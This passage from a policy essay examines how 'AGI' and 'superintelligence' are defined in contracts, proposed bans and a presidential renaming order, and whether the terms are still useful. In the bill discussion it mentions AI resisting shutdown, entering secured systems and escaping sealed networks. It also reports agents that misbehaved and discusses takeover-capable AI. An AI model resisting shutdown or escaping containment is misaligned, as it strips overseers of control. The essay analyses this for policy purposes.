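| From 2019 | OpenAI's board, using the charter's definition | Rights to the AGI and whatever OpenAI builds after it |
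| 2023, as reported | A test of whether the system can earn about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, its cloud's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers, and its access to OpenAI's research methods |
| April 2026 | Payments and the main licence no longer depend on it | Neither of these |

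The news site The Information reported the profit test in December 2024. An accountant could apply it more easily than the charter's definition, at least to profits OpenAI had already made. But it has little to do with intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion by selling a modest assistant to a billion people, while a superintelligence that its maker withheld from use for safety reasons would earn nothing.

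If OpenAI had built a system that was both AGI and superintelligent under the 2019 terms, its board could have immediately declared it AGI, and Microsoft would have had no right to what might be the most valuable product in history. If superintelligence had come years after AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the human-level systems first and to superintelligence later. The clause therefore needed only one threshold, AGI. A short interval between AGI and superintelligence would have made the declaration worth far more and given the two companies more reason to fight over the vague meaning of "AGI".

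The October 2025 terms made the declaration of AGI less important, because Microsoft's licence now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI. But an expert panel needs time to test a system and agree on a verdict. If the panel took six months and superintelligence followed AGI in three, OpenAI would already be sharing revenue from a superintelligence with Microsoft when the panel confirmed AGI.

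The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, computing-power thresholds would apply to its models. The negotiators chose a number for a condition that engineers might have to check during a project.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced most of the remaining AGI terms in their contract with dates. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology can do by then, and Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032 that is no longer exclusive. So when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, much less money depended on that claim. With billions at stake, the companies had tried relying on a board, reportedly a profit figure, and a panel to determine when AGI had arrived before they settled on dates. That is fairly good evidence that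 AGI makes a poor trigger for a contract, though OpenAI had other reasons to renegotiate, including its wish to sell through Microsoft's competitors.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

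Because this trigger is a forecast, the promise would still work if AGI and superintelligence arrived together. If the forecast was right, OpenAI would begin to help about two years before either existed. Tying the promise to superintelligence instead would gain nothing in that case. If superintelligence came well after AGI, as in the Metaculus crowd's forecast of a 28-month gap, the change would make the promise worse, because the rivals might keep racing until after AGI.

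The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether its promise applies. The crowd's median date for a weakly general AI is September 2027, so some project probably already has a better-than-even chance of meeting that low standard within two years, though perhaps none does of meeting the standard of Greenblatt's TED-AI. OpenAI also decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and it can make the question irrelevant by claiming to have reached AGI first. It has never publicly said that a rival meets the condition.

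### Banning superintelligence and allowing the rest

Several proposals would forbid superintelligence but leave weaker AI legal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They are concerned about systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

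An inspector couldn't apply that test before the system existed, and would have trouble applying it afterwards. "Essentially all" covers a very long list of tasks, and a machine could fail the test because of one weakness. A system that outdid every biologist and every hacker but was a poor judge of which research to pursue might remain legal. The ban would apply only once the last skill became superhuman, and that skill may have nothing to do with the danger. The wording is clear enough as a statement of what the signatories fear, but it would need a lot of work before it could be a law.

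The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence by three features. The system can pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, it matches or exceeds people in most domains, and it might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The second condition is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. A system that becomes AGI may therefore meet most of the bill's definition of superintelligence, even if the technology needs another ten years to outdo whole research fields.

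Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a stricter bill on 23 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity". It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one.

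The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the bill differently in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It lists among the bill's criteria for superintelligence the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. These may be part of what Roll Call calls precursor characteristics. The difference matters in practice because a team can put a model in a sealed network and see whether it breaks out, but no inspector can test whether a machine is capable of destroying humanity.

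The testable criteria also have a problem, which is that existing systems already seem to meet some of them. METR found that AI had probably accelerated research at Anthropic, and Crowell & Moring mentions recent security breaches involving AI agents. Language models can also deceive people if instructed to. Unless the final text sets a high minimum for each ability, a ban on "superintelligence" could cover models that most researchers wouldn't call AGI. Its supporters might accept that, but the ban would no longer apply only to the most advanced systems.

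Other politicians have built on the Sanders-Casar bill. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in November, proposes to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, another name for the research feedback loop. According to reports cited by Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a *Human Control Over AI Act*, which would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government sets up safeguards.

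### Whether the line needs a separate AGI stage

A law that allows AGI and forbids superintelligence makes sense only if a developer can stop between them. After building an AGI, the developer has to recognize that the next system would be illegal and not build it. If the same improvement produces both, the developer has no chance to stop, and the government has to either forbid AGI as well or accept that a company might break the law by accident while trying to build AGI.

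The distance between tested systems matters here as much as the calendar does. Developers don't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and tests can underestimate it afterwards. To be safe, a regulator would have to set the legal limit at or below

superintelligence bar − largest likely jump between models − largest likely testing error

In the earlier toy model, the human level was 0 and the superintelligence bar was 2. If a new AI system gains at most a third of a point and tests are wrong by at most half a point, the regulator can set the limit at about 1.2, and human-level machines stay legal. If gains can reach 1.5 points and errors 0.75, the limit falls to −0.25. The regulator would then have to ban machines slightly less capable than a person to be sure of preventing a superintelligence.

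A distinct AGI stage would also let officials test shutdown procedures on a human-level machine before anyone had to rely on them against a much more capable one. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut their systems down. That requirement doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. But if the first AGI were also superintelligent, the first real test of that capability would be on a machine that might be able to defeat it.

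People who prefer limits on particular abilities answer that nobody needs to identify AGI. A regulator can forbid models that give substantial help with a biological weapon, regardless of their other abilities. Leading AI companies already organise their safety policies mostly around thresholds for abilities such as hacking or doing AI research. A limit on automated research would be especially useful if the interval between AGI and superintelligence is short, since the research feedback loop is the main thing likely to shorten it.

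It is still hard to decide where such a limit should be. Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and a law against recursive self-improvement would have to specify whether that is too much or whether the limit is 50 or 100 percent. An ability can also have good uses that are hard to separate from bad ones. Casar hopes AI will lead to "medical breakthroughs", but a model good enough at biology to design new medicines could probably also help someone make a weapon.

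Limits on computing power have one large advantage, which is that an inspector can apply them before the system exists. Suppose a company plans to run 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an inspector who knew the plan could tell in advance that this model would be about three times over that line. (The California threshold triggers duties such as publishing a safety policy. It isn't a ban.)

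A fixed limit becomes less effective every year because improved methods need less computing to reach the same ability. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the government would have to lower a limit of 10^26 to about 4 × 10^24 after three years to keep the same ability out of reach. After ten years the limit would have to be about 2 × 10^21, which a single chip like the one in the example could do in seven weeks. A computing limit might therefore hold for several years while the largest models need huge data centres, but it couldn't be permanent. Companies can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training doesn't restrict.

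Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* avoids most of these definitions. According to Crowell & Moring, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and the power would extend to a company's internal use of a model. Covering internal use matters because the first superintelligence would probably exist inside a company before any release. But the secretary would have to learn of the danger and act in time, which seems doubtful if superintelligence follows AGI within weeks.

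So limits on abilities and computing power can achieve most of what a ban would without mentioning AGI, and inspectors could apply some of them now. They are worse at keeping everything short of superintelligence legal. A law can allow human-level machines and forbid far more capable ones only if there is a real gap between the two, and wording can't create that gap. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. He told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

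### The order that renamed AI

The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". A week later, on 29 September, he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies may leave older regulations, contracts and grants as they are. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text of the order.

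The order applies the new name to everything that a federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. It doesn't require any level of ability, so the name seems to cover a spam filter and a program that suggests films. In official American usage, super intelligence therefore existed long before AGI, and that usage wouldn't change if a machine crossed either threshold.

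Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition that Congress could make law. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that Kratsios had to assess whether the new definition should change or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. He also had to list any other statutes that would need amending. The new definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section, but that section contains only general praise that nobody could measure a machine against, such as the claim that today's systems "amplify human ingenuity".

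The deadline was 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*. No proposed definition had become public by the end of the month. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the order only requires him to send his proposal to the president.

Also on 28 November, Trump complained online that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He added that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, "will soon be making that term mandatory", but didn't say for whom. The SEC had announced no such rule by the following day, and Bream continued to use the old name.

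The SEC could put some pressure on publicly traded companies. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that the agency can define terms and treat similar ones as misleading to investors. SEC staff could also question companies that kept writing "AI" in their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic, mentions a 2015 appeals court ruling that the SEC couldn't force companies to use particular wording. William Birdthistle, a former director at the agency, thinks even all its powers together wouldn't be enough.

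### Who uses the new name

Some company heads changed their language without being ordered to. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce renamed its AIForce platform SIForce in October, days after Elon Musk promised to turn SpaceXAI into SpaceXSI, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports, citing CNBC, that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg switched terms when they presented their companies' third-quarter results. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis float ‘hall monitor-type’ AI* reproduces a late November exchange about using one AI to monitor others, in which Musk and Hassabis both wrote "AI/SI".

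Their choice of words is poor evidence of what they think the machines can do. Trump had written in October that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", a post that Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes. A company that wants government contracts or lenient rules has an obvious reason to go along with him.

The new usage also makes the autumn's debate harder to interpret. Part of the shift from "AGI" to "superintelligence" came after the president had applied the second term to every chatbot. When Musk claimed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis meant superintelligence had arrived, he presumably meant the older idea, since under the official meaning it had arrived decades ago. When an executive tells investors about "super intelligence" products, it is often impossible to know which meaning he intends.

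Federal agencies have mostly complied. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the term on 16 November and said the change created no new duties for companies that submit information to it, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. 72news.ru reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office.

### What happens to a ban on superintelligence

A bill that defines superintelligence would keep its definition if it became law, because an executive order can't change a statute. The Sanders-Casar ban would therefore not cover spam filters. Trump's order also makes an exception where the law provides otherwise.

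The danger would be greater if Congress adopted a general federal definition. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (Mondaq, 2026), the law firm Wiley expects any such change to affect contracts, grants and reporting duties that borrow the existing definition of AI. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law but kept the old definition, a later bill that used this definition to restrict superintelligence would restrict nearly all modern software that makes predictions. States could also keep using "superintelligence" in its older sense, so a company's product might count as superintelligence under federal law but fall far short of it under state law.

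The clash of meanings causes problems for politicians and voters sooner than for the courts. Trump writes "super intelligence" and the bill's sponsors write "superintelligence", but the two sound the same. Roll Call spelled Trump's new name for AI as one word in an article that also explained the older meaning. A voter who has learned from federal websites that super intelligence helps people renew passports may take a proposal to ban superintelligence for an attack on all AI. That could make the ban harder to pass, whatever its merits. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out the clash before Trump signed the order.

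The Sanders-Casar bill would also have the State Department seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Under the order, American diplomats writing letters for those talks would have to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for every AI system their own government uses, so they would need to attach the bill's definition to each letter.

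## Whether to keep, replace or drop the word "AGI"

Anyone who uses "AGI" carefully has to define it, and several writers think people should stop using the word. Some complain that it has too many meanings. Others think it has no coherent meaning, or that nothing important will happen on the day a machine becomes AGI.

### Too many meanings

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the word "AGI" once worked well. In a 2026 essay, she compares the idea of AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from a distance. While all programs were still narrow, people knew roughly what sort of machine "AGI" meant. They could also imagine AI improving evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, so that one machine would meet all the definitions at about the same time.

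AI has become very good at some things while staying poor at others, so today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. One person discussing AGI may mean a chatbot that uses tools, another a machine that could run civilisation without us, and a third a conscious copy of the human brain. Toner thinks the word stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT was plainly general but below human level at most things.

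Speakers could fix much of this by saying which definition they mean, but that wouldn't end the arguments. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree about timelines and risk, even when they share a definition.

This complaint would be just as valid if superintelligence were a century away. Faster progress might weaken it, because machines would meet the various definitions of AGI closer together in time. But faster progress can't end the disagreement between people who think AGI arrived years ago and people who think it hasn't arrived yet.

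### No coherent meaning

The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) argues in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* that nobody can define AGI in a useful way. If it means a machine that can solve every possible problem, the "No Free Lunch" theorem rules it out, because no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose the task is to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. For every string that continues with a zero, another starts the same way and continues with a one, so any guesser is right half the time across all possible strings.

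The theorem is a weaker objection than it sounds, because it gives patternless problems the same weight as the orderly ones that people usually face. The Legg-Hutter score gives simple tasks more weight, so a clever agent can score far higher than a random one. Also, few people who talk about AGI mean a machine that can solve every problem.

Togelius therefore tries a more modest definition. AGI would do perhaps 90 percent of economically important tasks that don't involve handling objects, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. It would need at most a short prompt or one example for each task. He thinks this definition fails too, because technology changes which tasks are important. Monks once copied books by hand, and typesetting used to be a trade. If a technology only has to take over the important mental work of its day to count as AGI, we have already reached AGI several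 times.

He considers limiting the list to tasks that were valuable in January 2025, but objects that AGI would then mean something else a year later. If the machine must also do every job that people will ever invent, we would have to wait decades to find out whether it was AGI.

A list with a date attached seems better than he allows, because even after it goes out of date, everyone can see which list a forecaster used. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, which they update from time to time. Metaculus judges superintelligence by what people could do in 2021.

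The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" and rejects the idea behind it. She told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children's minds change fast, which helps them learn quickly but makes them bad at long-term planning. She expects machines to face similar limits.

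A machine can get round some of these conflicts by using other programs. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a language model that is mediocre at chess but can download a chess engine and play better than any human. A machine could match people at most tasks by combining many abilities, even if Gopnik is right that no single ability lies behind all the others.

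Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even humans aren't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play much better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. When the argument came up online in December 2025, Demis Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Both say the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

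This is mostly an argument about the adjective "general". It may well describe humans badly, but the idea of a machine that matches the median person at most mental tasks is coherent. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the adjective matters when it describes the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think humans are general may aim only to imitate them. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and others, also argues that the field should give up this goal, but proposes several specific ones instead. Both papers give researchers good reasons to aim at something else, but they give the rest of us less reason to stop asking when machines will match people.

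### No event to mark

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, an explosion nobody could miss, and the bomb affected the war at once. They expect AGI to have neither a clear threshold nor an immediate effect. Companies would still have to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and legislators would have to write new rules. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy for similar reasons. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, and at that rate an economy takes more than 23 years to double.

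They also separate what a machine can do from the power people give it. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. A laboratory test can't settle that, so they conclude that nobody will know when a system is released whether it will transform anything. If a company declares that it has built AGI, businesses and governments have no reason to change their plans.

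Events in September 2026 partly support them. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models that month because its agents had misbehaved, not because its president had welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". But the misbehaviour also makes it harder to believe that people can simply choose how much power a machine gets.

The essay also argues that superintelligence needn't follow soon after AGI. Besides the familiar shortages of data and computing power, it cites researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. It acknowledges that this view could be wrong and favors early warning of AI that improves itself. But it argues that AGI wouldn't provide that warning, because a company could have either AGI or a strong research feedback loop without the other.

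Jensen Huang dismissed the milestone for a different reason. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (26 August 2026), an analyst asked him how self-improving AI and AGI would affect demand for the company's chips. Huang expected demand to rise further. He added that for many tasks "we've already achieved AGI", and that such milestones are "kind of senseless at this point". He cared instead that AI now did useful work at a profit, and that more computing power would bring more profit.

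Huang sells that computing power. NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106 percent in a year, and his statement on the results said "compute is revenue". A milestone might give a customer or a government a reason to stop and think, whereas demand for profitable work has no obvious end. But he also announced in September that AGI had arrived, so he apparently still found the word useful.

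TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* agrees with Huang that AGI is a nearly useless measure of progress, but objects to replacing it with profit. Scams are profitable, and replacing employees with a model that is 30 percent as good at a tenth of the price is also profitable for a while. Huang sells chips, which doesn't make him wrong about the word but is a good reason not to let him choose the new measure.

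### The argument that needs a short interval

People can believe for opposite reasons that AGI marks no event. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it because they think the effects of AI spread slowly. Someone who expects superintelligence within weeks of AGI could argue that nobody will have time to do anything before a far more important machine exists. This is the only argument for dropping the word that depends on superintelligence following soon. The complaints about ambiguity, incoherence and slow adoption would be just as strong if superintelligence never came.

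The word is most useful if the interval lasts a few years, which is also roughly what the evidence suggests. Governments could then do something between AGI and superintelligence. But they would first have to agree that AGI had arrived:

usable time = interval − time needed to agree that it has begun

If superintelligence follows AGI by 28 months and officials argue for a year about whether a machine counts as AGI, they have 16 months left. If they argue for three years, superintelligence arrives before they settle the question. So a vague definition can waste an interval that would otherwise have been long enough for them to act.

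### What defenders of the word say

Some defenders of "AGI" use it for the point after which AI could keep developing until it became superintelligent, even if every human stopped helping. They use "superintelligence" for the point after which people can no longer make corrections that the AI resists. Both points would matter even if they were only a week apart. The earlier one might matter more in that case, since it could be the last chance for people to change course.

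This is a good reason to have a word for that point, but "AGI" is a poor choice if it means a machine at the level of the median person. The median person can't design a computer chip, and even a machine that could would still depend on people if it had no robots to mine the copper and run the factory. These defenders need a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI set, and they could avoid confusion by using a more specific term.

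Another defence of "AGI" is that it lets people ask whether a design is general at all. Suppose general intelligence is a real, distinct property that humans have and calculators lack. If we could show that a design had it, we could infer that the design would eventually be able to do research, run businesses and learn jobs that don't exist yet. That might be easier than predicting each of these abilities separately. We couldn't infer the reverse, because a machine without general intelligence could still automate a great deal of work or help someone build a weapon.

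Critics reply that we should ask directly what a machine can do with the computing power available. Once someone has asked whether it can automate AI research, calling it AGI adds nothing. Defenders answer with a comparison to a mathematical series:

sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

The two sides are exactly equal with infinitely many terms, but a computer can add only finitely many. The three terms shown give 0.8417 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.8415, but they give 34.8 at x = 6, where the true value is about −0.28. A language model might likewise match people on tasks close to its training data and fail absurdly on unfamiliar ones. If so, its test scores could be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, and it would help to know what kind of system it is.

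The comparison also helps the critics. With nine terms, the series is within 0.005 of the right answer at x = 6. If larger models improve in the same way, they might approximate general intelligence well enough for anything people want done.

How useful it is to ask whether a design is an AGI depends on whether general intelligence is a single thing. Byrnes thinks most of human intelligence comes from one learning method, so he can learn a lot from the answer, while Gopnik would learn nothing. Nobody has settled this, and people need some name for general intelligence while they argue about whether it exists.

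Genewein and colleagues use the word more modestly, as the starting point for a study of what comes next. Their analysis doesn't depend on when AGI arrives or whether anybody notices, so the term can be a useful reference point even if it is inexact. They allow that AGI could be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of smartphones or the internet. The word works well in their report because it comes with a definition, and they instruct any AI assistant that summarises the report to include its characterisations of AGI and ASI.

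### Choosing a replacement

Toner thinks the best replacement depends on what the speaker wants to say. Someone who just means that AI still has a long way to go can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". Someone who predicts a sudden change should say what will cause it. She suggests fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips.

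Other candidates include Karnofsky's "transformative AI", Greenblatt's "TED-AI" (top-human-expert-dominating AI), and "takeover-capable AI", which could seize control from people. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) for a system that can learn to beat humans at anything they do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do.

| Term | Can anyone test for it? | Consequence it names | Is it still useful if superintelligence follows AGI within months? |
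|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Yes, inside a company, by checking whether research continues as well without people | Faster AI progress | Yes, it probably comes before superintelligence |
| AI as adaptable as people | Partly, by comparing how fast people and machines learn new jobs | Lasting job losses | Only briefly, since copies could pool what they learn and overtake people |
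| Self-sufficient AI | Only in parts, such as a power station without staff | AI can do without people | Yes, though it may come after superintelligence |
| Transformative AI | Only after the change has happened | Change as large as the industrial revolution | Yes, but it doesn't identify which machine caused the change |
| TED-AI | Yes, slowly, one profession at a time | None | Hardly, because it is close to superintelligence already |
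| Takeover-capable AI | Only in parts, such as hacking or deception | People could lose control | Yes, at whatever level of intelligence it appears |
| SAI | Partly, by timing how fast it learns chosen tasks | None | No, because it starts above the human level |

For anyone worried about a short interval, automated research is probably the best of these because it concerns the process most likely to shorten the interval, and a company can measure it before superintelligence exists. The word "fully" is a weakness, since research could speed up a great deal while people still did part of it. Sarma and colleagues instead suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or if it can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, so a government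 that wanted to use the research threshold would have to decide soon how to measure it.

SAI is harder to measure than the paper proposing it suggests. The paper rejects OpenAI's definition of AGI because evaluators would need an ever-growing list of tasks, and proposes measuring how fast a system learns instead. But evaluators would still have to choose which tasks to test and decide how to combine the results. Suppose one machine learns each of 20 jobs in a day, while another learns 19 of them in an hour each and the last in a year. The first machine is faster on average, since it averages 24 hours per job and the second 439, but the second learns 19 of the 20 jobs faster. The paper also leaves open which tasks outside human ability are useful enough to count.

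Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which has divided critics of the word "AGI". Togelius praises him for avoiding "AGI" and describing particular effects in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor object that his definition mixes abilities, such as proving theorems, with permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

Another option is to keep "AGI" and attach a length of time to it. AISafety.info describes Richard Ngo's proposal to classify systems by how long their tasks take a person. A one-second AGI can do most tasks that take a person a second, such as recognising an object in a picture, while a one-month AGI could develop a new app. Evaluators could test this much as METR measures time horizons. They would still have to decide which tasks to include and how often the machine must succeed, but people would no longer have to argue about which day AGI arrived.

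All this suggests keeping "AGI" for casual conversation, for reports that define it, and for discussing whether a design is general. A narrower term works better for making a decision or checking a forecast.

### Whether "superintelligence" is going the same way

In her essay, Toner recommends "superintelligence" as a short name for AI far beyond today's. She admits that the word is also vague, but thinks superintelligence is still distant enough for the term to be useful, as AGI was twenty years ago. One reader disagrees in a comment, saying that people have already begun to give the word strange and misleading definitions. Events in autumn 2026 support the reader's view. Musk applied the word to a machine because of one unchecked proof, and the president's order applied it to all AI.

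Some people who worry about AI have started to say "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine vastly smarter than all of humanity together. They expect the meaning of "superintelligence" to drift, because many researchers will want to use the word for machines that are somewhat better than people, or much better at only some things. They think it is easier to protect an important idea by giving it a clumsy name that nobody else will want than by correcting everyone who misuses an attractive one.

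Others think it is too early to give up the word. Bostrom's definition, taken seriously, does not cover a calculator or a chess program. If careful writers abandon a good word whenever advertisers misuse it, they will soon have to replace "overwhelming superintelligence" too.

"Overwhelming" is also a problematic word because it depends on the world as well as on the machine. A machine half as capable as all of humanity working together could still win if people put only a tenth of their combined ability into stopping it. Better defences might stop the same machine, even if it were just as intelligent. Critics of the term therefore prefer to describe the danger directly, for example as takeover-capable AI.

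They also want to distinguish a machine that people can't control from a weaker one that could build such a machine. People can still limit the weaker one by denying it chips and money, but if it got them, it might need only months or a few years to build the stronger one. A machine could therefore exceed the best humans and still leave people some time to act, so the interval before "overwhelming" superintelligence may matter as much as the interval after AGI.

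For now, the term "superintelligence" is less disputed than "AGI", because no existing system meets Bostrom's definition. But machines will probably become superhuman at most things before they become superhuman at everything, and people may then disagree about superintelligence as they now do about AGI.

### "AGI will arrive by 2030"

A forecaster who says "AGI will arrive by 2030" could mean any of the sentences below, and they are very different claims.

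| By the end of 2030 ... | What the speaker has to believe |
|---|---|
| A machine will match the median person at most mental tasks | Very little about jobs or danger. Some people think this has already happened |
| An AI company's research will go on just as well without human researchers | AI will get good at choosing projects as well as carrying them out |
| A machine will learn new office jobs as quickly as a new employee | Developers will largely solve continual learning |
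| Machines could run mines, power stations and chip factories without people | Robots will become far more capable, and factories will make them in huge numbers, within about four years |
| AI will have changed society as much as the industrial revolution did | Companies and governments will adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity |
| A machine will match the best experts at virtually every mental task | Something close to superintelligence will exist |
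| A machine could take control from people who tried to stop it | Human defences will be too weak for whatever machines exist by then |
| A machine will be able to learn to beat people at anything they do | AI will learn better than people do, even in trades such as plumbing |

Someone can be confident about some of these and doubt others. They might be 90 percent sure that a machine will match the median person by 2030, but think there is only a 10 percent chance that, if one does, society will change on the scale of the industrial revolution by the same date, which makes the chance of both 9 percent. If they said they were 90 percent sure of "AGI" by 2030, a listener who took the word to mean transformative AI would think they were confidently predicting something they consider very unlikely.

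The definition of "AGI" can greatly affect how a forecast compares with survey results. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is therefore 17 or 86 years earlier than the median, depending on which definition is used. Sarma and colleagues report that these medians had moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, respectively, in a single year.
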